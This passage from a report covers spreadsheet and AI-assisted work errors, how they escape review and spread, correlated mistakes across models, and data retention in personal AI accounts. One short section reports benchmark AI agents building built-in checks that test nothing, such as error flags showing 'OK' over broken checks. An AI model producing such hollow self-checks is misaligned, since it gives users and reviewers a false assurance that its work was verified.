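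Experience with spreadsheets doesn't reliably prevent errors. In the Wall Task, the difference in error rates between undergraduates and business students with at least 250 hours of experience was not statistically significant. Experience may still help, because the experienced group had only 17 people and its cell error rate was half as high (1.1% against 2.2%). Panko cites studies in other fields in which experienced people also make about half as many errors as beginners. But even a rate of 1.1% gives 100 linked cells a 67% chance of at least one error. In a study by Galletta and co-authors, people with more than 250 hours of spreadsheet work inspected spreadsheets faster than those with little or none but found no more errors.

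The likely reason is a lack of feedback. Expert bridge players judge their chances well because they see how each hand turns out and analyze it. Blackjack dealers see just as many hands but don't need to analyze them, and they judge no better than the public. Spreadsheet authors are more like the dealers. A faulty program often crashes, but a faulty spreadsheet usually produces a plausible number, so its author may never learn that it was wrong.

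Two things did help in Panko's experiments. Telling students how many of their predecessors had got each problem wrong raised the proportion who got both problems right from 7% to 25%, though there were only 55 students and the difference is significant at the 5% level only on a one-sided test. Working together seemed to help far more, with 27% of groups of three making an error, compared with 86% of individuals. That comparison has only 15 groups, but it is relevant to hidden AI use, because employees who hide how they work also lose the help of colleagues who might have spotted their mistakes.

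### How many errors matter

Panko's figures measure how common errors are but not how much damage they do. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, tried to measure the damage in 25 working spreadsheets from two consulting companies, a financial firm, a manufacturer and a college. Two researchers audited each spreadsheet independently, then asked the person who built it about every suspicious cell. They corrected the real errors and recorded how much the most important affected figure changed.

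The audits of 25 spreadsheets raised 381 issues, of which 117 were errors. Nine spreadsheets had no errors. Correcting 47 of the errors did not change any figures, often because the formula pointed to the wrong cell but that cell happened to contain the right value. The other 70 errors were in 11 spreadsheets. Where the researchers could calculate a percentage, about 70% of these errors changed the figure by less than 10%. But four changed it by more than 100%, and the largest error exceeded $100 million.

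Many of the people who built the spreadsheets were not surprised by the errors. Some had known that a formula "wasn't quite right" but thought the answer was close enough, and few believed that the errors made their spreadsheet useless. Powell and colleagues conclude that devastating errors are rare, but they leave open whether the builders were right to be unconcerned.

This audit is the best evidence that the alarming error counts overstate the danger. It probably understates the danger somewhat, because the volunteers chose which spreadsheets to submit and the researchers asked for ones the volunteers understood well. An audit like this also can't detect that a spreadsheet solves the wrong problem, and the researchers had no practical way to check most of the input data.

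Aurigemma and Panko criticize the same team's earlier study, which found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells in 50 spreadsheets. Inspectors spent an average of 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet without speaking to its author, and software led them to about 80% of the errors they found. The inspectors may therefore have missed many planning errors. The later study partly addresses this objection because the researchers interviewed the people who built the spreadsheets.

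Of the 117 errors in the 25 spreadsheets, 66 were in two files from one organization, while all five files from a small consulting company had none. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008) suggests that the company must have used a rigorous software engineering process, but this is a guess. The organizations did not take more care where more was at stake. One of the best spreadsheets scheduled nurses and doctors at a medical practice, where a mistake would have meant an awkward shift, while some of the worst calculated tax liabilities in the billions for a major financial firm.

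### What turns an error into a disaster

If important spreadsheets are no more accurate than trivial ones, the damage from errors should depend mostly on what people use the spreadsheets for. Thorne and Collins (2026) reach this conclusion in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, which covers 121 publicly reported failures between 1995 and 2026. The cases come from an archive of "horror stories" kept by the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group, an association of researchers and practitioners. Thorne and Collins started from broad groupings suggested by ChatGPT, revised them by reading every case, and put each case in one of twelve categories.

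| Category | What went wrong | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Formula and logic | Wrong formula, cell reference or model | 35 |
| Data entry | Someone typed or transcribed a wrong value | 19 |
| Data handling | Copying, sorting or merging introduced an error | 17 |
| Hidden or embedded data | A shared file contained concealed sensitive data | 12 |
| Governance and overdependence | No version control, or too much reliance on one person or file | 10 |
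| Capacity and format | The program cut off data or silently converted it | 6 |
| Deliberate manipulation | Someone used a spreadsheet to fabricate or conceal | 6 |
| Design and usability | The layout misled or defeated its users | 5 |
| Unclassified | Public reports gave no mechanism | 5 |
| Disclosure | Someone sent or published the wrong file | 3 |
| Broken links | A link between sheets or files failed | 2 |
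| Security | An attacker exploited a spreadsheet | 1 |

The first three categories cover ordinary slips in routine work and account for 71 of the 121 incidents. In 1995 an accountant for Fidelity's Magellan fund left out a minus sign and recorded a $1.3 billion loss as a gain. In 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund reported losing about $92 million because someone had entered a wrong date. But in 32 cases, more than a quarter, the harm didn't require a wrong number. In the most serious of these, a British Ministry of Defence spreadsheet exposed the details of about 18,700 Afghan applicants in hidden rows.

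Thorne and Collins argue that the size of a spreadsheet error matters less than the importance of the decisions that depend on the spreadsheet. The drinks group Conviviality made a £5.2 million arithmetic error in 2018, which contributed to its collapse because the company was already fragile. A similar kind of mistake in Snyder County, Pennsylvania, led to the discovery of $330,000 in unexpected revenue.

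The archive can't show how often any of this happens, because it leaves out unnoticed errors, near misses and failures that no one traced to a spreadsheet. It contains only cases that someone thought worth reporting, so it also can't show how much more likely an error is to cause harm in an important spreadsheet than in a trivial one. Reports of hidden data rose from two before 2015 to eight since 2020, but closer attention from regulators and the press could explain part of the increase. The finding about importance is still convincing, because Powell and colleagues independently found that high-stakes spreadsheets were no better made than others.

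The best-known case is the London Whale, in which JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion in 2012 on a huge position in credit derivatives. The bank used a new model to estimate how much it might lose on the position, a figure called value at risk. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* reports that staff ran the model by copying and pasting data by hand between Excel files. One formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the risk look smaller, though the spreadsheets didn't make the trades. InvestmentNews' *Hardy har VAR* reports that the bank first gave its average value at risk for early 2012 as $67 million, then revised it to $129 million. That gap reflects the whole faulty model, so it doesn't measure the effect of the formula alone.

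The bank's own model reviewers had noted that the manual process was "error prone", according to ISG Research's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013), but the bank used the tool anyway. Approving a tool does little for safety if nobody has to fix the problems that reviewers find.

In the other famous case, which Thorne and Collins recount, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff of Harvard reported in 2010 that economies grow much more slowly when public debt exceeds 90% of GDP, and many governments used the result to defend austerity. Thomas Herndon and co-authors later obtained the spreadsheet and found that an averaging formula omitted five countries, which they could see because the spreadsheet still contained the formula. They also disputed other choices of method, so the spreadsheet error was only part of the problem.

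### What control programs achieve

Organizations that try to control end-user computing usually start by listing the spreadsheets that matter. The bank in *Controlling End User Computing Applications* asked its managers to list their critical tools and apply controls on versions, changes, access, recovery, documentation and testing. Several highly critical files were left off because nobody felt they owned them. Others were missed because staff used them so routinely that they no longer thought of them as separate tools. Inventories also go out of date quickly because employees constantly create and retire spreadsheets. One global company eased this problem with an online register that owners could update themselves, according to *A Practical Approach to Managing Spreadsheet Risk in a Global Business* (2010).

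The controls were hard to apply afterwards. One of the bank's spreadsheets compared trading records with the general ledger using a 400-line macro, and someone then heavily edited the results by hand. The project team had to rebuild this process before it could add controls. The bank later suspended the project after a change of executives, and neither the IT nor the operational risk department would take charge of it.

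*Defining and Adopting an EUC Policy* (Turner, 2019) describes a more durable program at Wesleyan Assurance Society, a British insurer with about 1,500 staff. Employees rated each tool for complexity and for how much depended on it, then answered questions about backups, testing, access and whether a second person could repair it. The answers determined the tool's color rating. Of 158 tools, 8 were red (needing urgent action), 14 amber, 116 green and 20 blue. Some red tools improved to amber or green after their owners introduced better controls.

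Neither organization measured whether its controls reduced errors. The insurer tracked colors, and it had no record of earlier losses for comparison because it had reported no spreadsheet problems before it started. The bank's team tracked the proportion of critical tools with no quality checks and said it would have liked data on actual losses. These programs can show that an organization knows more about its spreadsheets and manages them more carefully, which is useful, but they can't show that the numbers are more accurate.

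The evidence on individual techniques is a little better. In 2000 Panko concluded that only cell-by-cell inspection had been shown to work. Putting all the inputs in a separate section, which guides often recommend, made almost no difference in an unpublished test. Panko also doubted that glancing over the results to see whether they look reasonable does much good.

Thorne and Collins recommend comparing a total with an independent record as a basic check. This doesn't require anyone to find the faulty cell. They cite the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com, which paid out A$10.5 million by mistake and didn't notice for seven months because nobody compared the payment with the intended refund. However, the evidence for this check comes from failures it would have caught, not from a trial.

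Proper inspection takes too much time to use on every spreadsheet. Aurigemma and Panko describe commercial inspections in which three to five people each spend about 50 hours. One accounting department at the British insurer used thousands of spreadsheets. Inspecting one thousand of them this way would take at least 150,000 hours, or roughly 80 years of one person's full-time work. Organizations therefore have to choose which spreadsheets to inspect, and sorting them into risk tiers is a reasonable way to do it.

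But the tiers depend on what employees report about their own tools, and the experiments on overconfidence suggest that employees will report too little risk. At the insurer, 81% of managers' returns indicated negligible risk. Managers resisted most when a weakness had to go on the company's risk register, where internal auditors and eventually executives would see it. A tip-off revealed one of the more urgent problems. A cluster of spreadsheets was making up for the shortcomings of some very old IT systems, and the only person who could maintain it was leaving within a month.

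## How do errors in AI-assisted work arise, pass review and spread?

The spreadsheet studies measured mistakes that people made themselves. When an employee drafts work with an AI assistant, the model may make the mistake instead. That mistake usually does little harm unless the user misses it, a colleague who reviews the work misses it too, and others then build on the result. This can happen whether or not the employer approved the tool. When the use is unsanctioned, however, the reviewer may not know that AI played a part, and there is no record of where the work came from.

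In 2025, West Midlands Police assessed the risk of a football match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. Its intelligence mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that Microsoft's Copilot had invented the match, and that the false claim helped to justify a ban on Maccabi's supporters. The chief constable repeatedly denied to Parliament that AI tools were involved, then admitted it in January 2026. The force may have approved Copilot for such searches, so the case illustrates how an error spreads rather than the effect of using AI without approval.

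### What models get wrong

Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2026), in *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*, tried out five ChatGPT add-ons that build spreadsheets and tested the best one in detail. It ran on ChatGPT 4o, which was already old when the paper came out, so the trials are a better guide to the kinds of errors these tools make than to how often they make them today.

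The add-on solved seven of eight problems, each one or two sentences long, with a correct spreadsheet that could be reused with new inputs. It failed on a problem about how much a man spends if he buys apples every day for a month. The add-on made up 30 daily prices and quantities and calculated each day's cost correctly. It then multiplied each cost by the number of apples again and added up the results as "Total Spending", which came to about $1,352 instead of about $160. Most people would notice that $1,352 is too much for a month's apples, but a total eight times too high might look reasonable in a forecast for an unfamiliar business.

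The same tool gave inconsistent results on the Wall Task, a pricing problem long used to test people. One run gave correct prices but no formulas. When the researchers accepted the tool's offer to make the spreadsheet "dynamic", it produced a model they would have congratulated a student on. In another run, when they did not tell it to use formulas, it produced a file that Excel had to repair, with some formulas right, some wrong and some missing. The researchers made only a handful of runs. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (Thorne, 2025) tested a wider range of models on a version of the task and lists 16 that priced both walls correctly and four that did not.

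Newer models handle small problems well, so researchers now set them work that would take a professional hours or days. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested about 20 AI agents on building 101 financial models from scratch. An agent's numbers counted as correct only if it answered every question about the finished model correctly, and one task had 130 questions. The best agent did this 59% of the time on tasks of medium difficulty or harder, and 45% of the time on the hardest tasks. The highest overall pass rate was 16%, because a pass also required a workbook that other people could follow and reuse. The paper reports no human baseline, so it is unclear whether a professional would have done better.

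*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested whether agents could answer a colleague's question about an existing workbook. Professionals in 13 fields wrote 70 such requests, and an answer passed only if it met every point on an expert's checklist. Gemini 4 Argon, the best of 20 configurations, passed on 38.3% of attempts, and the median was 19.3%. The professionals started from tasks on which AI had already failed them, so agents should do better on ordinary office questions.

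Poeltl and colleagues traced 44% of the agents' numerically wrong workbooks to misread instructions. For example, agents paid staff a full month's salary twice a month. Another 28% came from a lack of professional judgment, such as comparing a profit figure that included other income with a budget figure that excluded it. For the Claude and GPT agents, these two causes explained 85% of the wrong workbooks, while faults in building or delivering the spreadsheet model explained 13%. The strongest agents made far fewer building errors than weaker ones, but no fewer errors of reading and judgment.

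These errors resemble the planning errors in student spreadsheets, which human inspectors caught less often than typing errors. As models improve, a growing share of their mistakes will probably be of this kind.

An answer can also be wrong because it leaves something out. In one test by Garre and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had to list the codes that mark housebound patients in a clinical data file. It gave three correct codes and missed the other five, so a reader who checked each code on the list would have found no error. In another test, it recommended two products and said the workbook did not identify who was handling a pending certification. Another tab identified the responsible party and showed that only one of the products was ready.

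Whether the company has approved the tool has little to do with these problems. When Poeltl and colleagues ran the same model through different commercial products, numerical accuracy stayed about the same. But an employee with a free personal account may get a weaker model than the company would pay for, and the weaker models in the benchmark failed on more tasks. A personal account also lacks the company's context. Every agent in the benchmark received written house standards, but an outside assistant has none unless the employee pastes them in, so it may more often misjudge what the company wants.

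### What the user notices

The user is the first person who could catch the mistake, and often the only one who knows that AI was involved. Grossman and colleagues use the term "problem of confidence" for the user's difficulty in being sure of a spreadsheet that someone or something else built. They list five requirements for a reusable spreadsheet, and anyone can confirm four of them by switching Excel to show its formulas: each input has its own cell, formulas do the calculations, the formulas contain no typed-in numbers, and the cells have suitable labels.

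The fifth requirement, accuracy, is much harder to confirm. A user can run test cases or read each formula, but test cases seldom exist, because people usually build a spreadsheet to answer a question that nobody has worked out before. Simple tests, such as setting every input to zero, catch only certain errors. The researchers could check their own trials in a minute or two because the models were small and they already had correct versions. They conclude that the tools do not suit novices, because users need enough skill to evaluate the formulas. Yet novices have the most to gain from these tools.

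Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time, for instance against other online sources. That could include people who check only one answer in twenty, and people who check may still miss errors.

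How people check AI output may matter more than how often they check it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 professional analysts who first looked at what the AI tool had done, and only asked whether the result made sense once something looked off. This is efficient, but it misses errors that don't look wrong, such as a misread instruction or an incomplete list. The paper also cites evidence that people rely on AI more when checking it takes more effort.

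Errors are even harder to notice in fluent text. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, had 15 models write answers to 737 legal questions without internet access. In the answers they checked for citations, only about half of the legal provisions were correct, and the rest were the wrong provision or did not exist. Models whose answers addressed the question more directly tended to be less accurate (a rank correlation of −0.46 across the 15 models). A reader who judges answers by how directly they address the question would therefore often trust the less accurate model.

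Seeing a tool fail makes people only slightly more careful. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. If the tool kept up its record, that chance was worth about $0.45 to people who had seen one failure and $0.25 to people who had seen five. The average bid was $0.27 in the first group and $0.21 in the second. Participants were cautious even about the more reliable tool, but their bids differed too little between the two.

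Seeing an AI answer also seems to make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and participants were paid for accuracy. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants who received a language model's explanation of an AI answer accepted more answers and were worse at detecting errors. They trusted the explanation no more than other participants trusted the source document, but they had more trust in the AI that wrote the answer.

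Prompting employees to think critically about AI output may help them judge it, but the effect depends on the prompt. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for office projects, some of which contained errors. Their judgments were most accurate with a prompt about the plan's assumptions, while a "what if" prompt made them less accurate than no prompt.

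A user may also rely on checks that the AI built into the work, but Poeltl and colleagues found that these often test nothing. In one workbook, an agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years and then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which an average always does. Dozens of workbooks had an overall error flag that could show "OK" while some of the checks behind it were broken.

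Unsanctioned use can also weaken the user's own check, because employees who hide a tool are less likely to ask a colleague to look at its answers. Half of respondents in the Melbourne survey said they use AI instead of collaborating with colleagues, according to the University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*. That figure includes approved tools.

### What a colleague notices

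Colleagues notice AI-assisted work when it is visibly poor. Researchers at BetterUp Labs, part of the coaching company BetterUp, and at Stanford's Social Media Lab call it "workslop". Fortune (2025) quotes their definition as AI-generated work that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to advance a task. In a September 2025 survey of 1,004 full-time American desk workers, reported by BetterUp, 40% believed they had received workslop in the past month. On average, respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received. Managers reported receiving it more often than other staff (54% against 38.5%), possibly because they review what others produce.

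The cost estimates from this research need careful reading. Entrepreneur's *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers* gives a sample of 1,150 and an average of about two hours lost per case. The Decoder reports a cost of $186 per employee a month, and more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. But $186 a month for all 10,000 employees would be $22 million a year. The two figures agree only if the $186 applies to the roughly 40% who receive workslop. The estimates also rest on recipients' memories and beliefs, and BetterUp sells services to employers worried about staff productivity.

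The recipients could usually only guess that AI had produced the work. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, found that people do not reliably beat chance at telling AI content from human content, and do worse with text than with images or voices. Evaluators often took AI-written documents for human work and rated them as better. The workslop figures therefore probably include some poor human work that recipients blamed on AI. They also leave out AI work that looked good but was wrong, the kind most likely to pass review.

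A reviewer who knows that AI produced a draft can look for the mistakes that models typically make, such as invented sources, incomplete lists or a misread request. Otherwise, the reviewer has to rely on the usual signs, including the colleague's reputation and the quality of the writing. Clear, orderly prose is much weaker evidence that the author thought the matter through now that an AI assistant can produce it for anyone. The University of Melbourne reports that 55% of employees who use AI have passed off AI-generated material as their own, and its researchers argue that this makes AI errors hard to identify and correct.

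However, there is little evidence that a simple label helps. In the Microsoft experiment on code review, a note that the author had used AI did not change how reviewers rated the code. Butler and colleagues also found no effect when they analyzed only the 1,341 reviews of the three code samples that came from earlier research. They did not measure how many bugs reviewers caught, so the label could still have helped reviewers find errors, though if it made them look harder at the code, one might expect some change in the ratings. A note about which parts came from AI and what the user had already checked would probably be more useful.

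*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that if reviewers cannot verify whether someone used AI, they have to suspect every submission, so honest human work also takes more effort to review. Software that claims to detect AI text does not solve this, as popular detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays by non-native English writers. The paper also argues that overloaded reviewers keep approving work, but do so in batches or judge by the author's affiliation and reputation, and the process still looks like review from outside. The paper makes this argument about institutions that handle applications and does not measure the effect, but the same could happen wherever AI lets staff write more reports while the number of people who read them stays the same.

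### When the reviewer also asks an assistant

A busy reviewer may paste the draft into an AI assistant and ask it to find mistakes. This helps less if the assistant makes the same mistakes as the model used to write the draft. Several studies suggest that these shared mistakes, called correlated errors, are common.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33%. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies.

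Manrique and colleagues found a similar pattern in 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. On questions that models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 60%. If it is the share of failing models that picked the most popular wrong answer, roughly three in four pairs of failing models would agree, because a pair disagrees when only one of the two picked that answer.

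In the Wall Task, for example, two of the models that Thorne tested, one from Mistral and an older GPT-4, gave the same wrong price for both walls, £748.80 too high. The labor in the original task costs exactly that much with benefits and profit included, so both models apparently charged for it twice. Anyone who used one model to check the other would have taken the matching prices as confirmation.

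Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models consistently overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The overrating was greatest for models from its own company or family.

The following example uses invented numbers to show how this could affect a review. Suppose 4% of the figures in an AI-assisted report are wrong. If a colleague checks them independently and catches 60% of the errors, as the average inspector did in the spreadsheet experiments, 1.6% of the figures remain wrong. If the colleague instead asks an assistant that repeats three quarters of the original errors, and accepts its answers, 3% remain wrong. The last column of the table uses the formula for linked calculations from the spreadsheet research.

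| Who checks the report (illustrative) | Figures still wrong | Chance that a result built on 25 of them contains an error |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4% | 64% |
| A colleague who catches 60% of errors | 1.6% | 33% |
| A colleague who only asks an assistant that repeats three quarters of the errors | 3% | 53% |
| A colleague who asks the assistant and then also checks independently | 1.2% | 26% |

In this example, the assistant does as well as the independent colleague only if it repeats no more than 40% of the original errors. Nobody has measured that share for ordinary office work. The 60% that Kim and colleagues found is a different measure, because it counts only questions that both models got wrong, and a second model will get some of the first one's mistakes right. The same assistant in a new chat is likely to repeat more of the errors than a different assistant would. Using the assistant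 does no harm if the colleague still checks independently, assuming that the two don't tend to miss the same errors. The danger is that the colleague will rely on the assistant instead of checking independently.

Unsanctioned use makes errors harder to catch because a reviewer may not know that a draft came from ChatGPT. The reviewer may then ask ChatGPT to check its own work and take the answer as a second opinion, rather than using a different model or going back to the source documents.

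### How the mistake enters other work

Once a colleague has accepted the work, one mistake can affect many results. One task from Poeltl and colleagues requires a company's daily accounts over ten years. If an agent fails to deduct a $100 expense from the cash balance, every later balance is wrong, and so is any valuation that depends on those balances.

A spreadsheet built by AI can also be correct when the user hands it over and go wrong later. On that ten-year task, only one agent answered all 130 questions correctly, but its workbook had the dates and the ten-year period typed in, and it broke when key inputs changed substantially. *MBABench* (2026), an earlier benchmark, found that the Excel add-ins from Anthropic and OpenAI tended to type in values where a formula belonged. A colleague who later changes an input in such a workbook may still see the old total.

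People also introduce errors into correct spreadsheets without using AI. Coblenz, Yim and colleagues (2026), in *Kale*, asked five graduate students what happens to a sum when someone inserts a row directly above the cells it adds up. None knew that the sum leaves out the new row. In a larger study of 25 people, participants rearranging tables in Google Sheets often introduced hidden bugs. Someone who builds a spreadsheet by hand knows roughly which cells depend on which, but an employee who got it from an AI assistant may not, and the next person to inherit it knows even less.

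Text is easier to reuse than a spreadsheet and harder to question. When someone copies an invented fact from a chat into a briefing, and two other reports quote the briefing, a later reader finds three documents that agree. The claim then looks better supported, though all three documents rely on one answer that nobody checked. The missing record of where the passage came from matters most here, because only that record would reveal their shared source.

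The police case suggests how hard it can be to find out later how an error arose. The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how the force had assessed the match. The inspectors gathered about 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews, though their inquiry covered much more than the invented match. According to their report, as quoted by Commsrisk, the chief constable was still denying the use of AI when another interviewee confirmed that the claim came from a Copilot search. The head of an organization can give a wrong account of how a document was produced if the document doesn't record it. Tracing affected work is harder when employees use personal accounts, because the organization can usually see less of them than of tools it runs itself.

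### Do different tools make different mistakes?

A large organization has many teams that answer similar questions, and it can matter a great deal whether they make the same mistakes at the same time.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 teams must each decide how to apply a new tax rule. Without AI, each team has a 5% chance of getting it wrong, independently of the others, so five teams get it wrong on average. The chance that 20 or more do is about one in ten million. Now suppose all the teams use AI. There is a 1% chance that all the models share a failure that makes every team wrong, and each team has a further 1% chance of making its own mistake. The average falls to about two wrong teams (100 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 2), but on one question in a hundred, all 100 teams are wrong.

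Over 100 questions like this, the teams with AI would make about 200 errors instead of 500, and half of the 200 would fall on a single question. That is clearly better for routine work, but it may not be for a decision such as a safety limit or the tax treatment of a whole product line, where the company can absorb a few wrong answers but not a hundred. Scattered errors are also easier to discover, because teams that compare results will find that they disagree, which doesn't happen when every team makes the same error.

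A shared failure rate of about 1% is plausible. In the Colombian benchmark, all 15 models missed 5 of the 305 multiple-choice questions, or 1.6%. Some of these were poor questions, including one that required a document the models had not received, so the real rate of shared failure may be lower. But it may be higher within a company, where only the few assistants that staff use need to fail together.

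The evidence suggests that errors are only modestly more varied when unsanctioned use leads some staff to ChatGPT, some to Claude and some to Gemini than when everyone uses the one assistant the company bought. In the first data set that Kim and colleagues analyzed, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after allowing for accuracy. In the second, the difference was about 7 points. Accuracy mattered at least as much in the first data set, where agreement rose by about 5 points for each standard deviation of improvement in either model. Manrique and colleagues likewise found that models grouped by ability, not by vendor. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Employees who each choose the best assistant they can find may therefore end up with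 much the same mistakes.

Polling several models has the same limit. In the Colombian benchmark, a majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Part of this gap arose because weak models' votes counted as much as strong models' votes. But given the models' average accuracy of 75%, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time if their mistakes had been independent.

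Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the quarter of applicants that a language model ranks highest. If the employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere (0.75^20). When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Shared error explains only part of this, because some of those applicants must have been poor matches for the job, but choosing different models did not make the employers' decisions independent.

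Studies that count identical wrong answers are better evidence that AI models fail alike than the error correlation reported in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But the human range comes from earlier research on other questions. Spiro also measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Any two forecasters' errors therefore include the same outcome, which raises their correlation even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half the events happened and two people picked their forecasts at random with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.8 (0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.0625)).

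Spiro's second result is more reassuring. If people absorbed the models' errors, forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus should have drifted towards the models' answers after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Forecasts on 179 questions open at the time did move in that direction, but no more than the forecasters' own progress towards the truth would explain. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The forecasters were also far more accurate than any of the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models, unlike an office worker with a deadline and an unfamiliar tax rule.

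Different tools still make somewhat different mistakes. In the main data set of Kim and colleagues, when two models are both wrong, they give different answers about 40% of the time. For 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. When two assistants disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the disagreement is worth checking. But people can only do this if they compare the answers and know which tool produced each one. Employees who hide which assistant they use may well make more varied mistakes than colleagues who all use the company's, but nobody can use that variety to find errors.

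## What happens to company data put into a personal AI account?

An employer cannot open a chat in an employee's personal account, but the AI provider holds a copy. The employee's settings largely determine how long the provider keeps that copy and whether it may train models on it. If the chat contains a client's contract, the employer has lost control of a document it may have promised to protect, and usually doesn't know it.

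### Following one document

Suppose an account manager at an insurer pastes a client's contract into the free version of ChatGPT and asks for a summary. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, stores the text on its own and its suppliers' systems in the United States and elsewhere. The chat stays in the account until the employee deletes it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from view at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it has already separated the chat from the account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. If the employee uploaded the contract as a file, ChatGPT may have saved the file separately, in which case deleting the chat does not remove it.

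OpenAI may also train its models on the chat unless the employee has opted out, and opting out covers only new conversations. Even after opting out, an employee who rates an answer with a thumbs up or down releases the whole conversation for training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. A model trained on the contract is unlikely to reproduce it for a competitor, though companies often fear this. Models do sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, but mainly passages that appeared there many times, whereas one person pasted this contract once.

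Company data is more likely to be exposed by people who can read the chats. OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and contractors to read them to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It asks users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want anyone to review. Anyone who gets the employee's password can also read the chat history. The employee can still read it after moving to a competitor, because the account stays open when the job ends.

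If an employee signed up for ChatGPT with a work email address and the company later registers its email domain with OpenAI, the company can gain control of the account. An administrator might then be able to read, export or delete its contents, according to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*. The company normally can't access an account created with a private address.

### Personal and business terms

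Other providers handle personal accounts somewhat differently. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default, but human reviewers read some of them to improve its services. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Since 2025, Anthropic has asked personal users of Claude whether it may train on their chats. If they agree, it may keep the data for up to five years with identifying details removed, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.

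| Account | Does the provider train on chats? | How long does it keep them? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Only if the organization opts in | As long as the organization's administrators decide |
| Gemini, personal | Yes, unless the user turns off the activity setting | 18 months by default, or up to three years after human review |
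| Gemini app in Google Workspace | Only with the organization's permission | 18 months by default; administrators can choose 3 or 36 |
| Claude, personal | Only if the user allows it | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training |
| Claude for Work | Only if the organization agrees | Until someone deletes them, then up to 30 days |

Business accounts can store data for as long as personal ones. Google's default is 18 months for both. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a chat from either kind of account, the company keeps it for up to two years. Some businesses had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing, but since June 2026 they have had to accept 30 days of storage to use its strongest models, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

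Business terms mainly change who makes decisions about the data. The organization's administrators can set how long chats are kept and export them for an investigation. The provider also gives up most of its uses of the data. For example, Google promises business customers that it will neither train its models on their prompts nor let people review them without permission. The free and business versions of a product can look almost identical, so employees who use the free one may not realize that different terms apply.

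A court can override either kind of terms. In 2025 the New York Times, which was suing OpenAI, obtained an order that made OpenAI keep chats its users had deleted. The order covered the free and paid personal plans and Team, a plan for smaller businesses, but not ChatGPT Enterprise. It ended on September 26, but OpenAI still holds some data from April to September 2025 in a restricted system, according to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). OpenAI may therefore still have a contract that an employee pasted into a personal account that June, even if the employee deleted the chat.

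### Samsung and CISA

The best-known leaks happened at Samsung's semiconductor division in 2023, just after it allowed staff to use ChatGPT. Korean press reports described three incidents within about three weeks. One engineer pasted in faulty source code from a database used in measuring chips and asked for a fix. Another employee pasted in code for identifying defective equipment, and a third transcribed a recorded meeting and asked ChatGPT for the minutes. Samsung first capped the length of prompts, then banned generative AI tools on company devices in May. It couldn't have bought a business version of ChatGPT instead, because OpenAI didn't introduce one until August.

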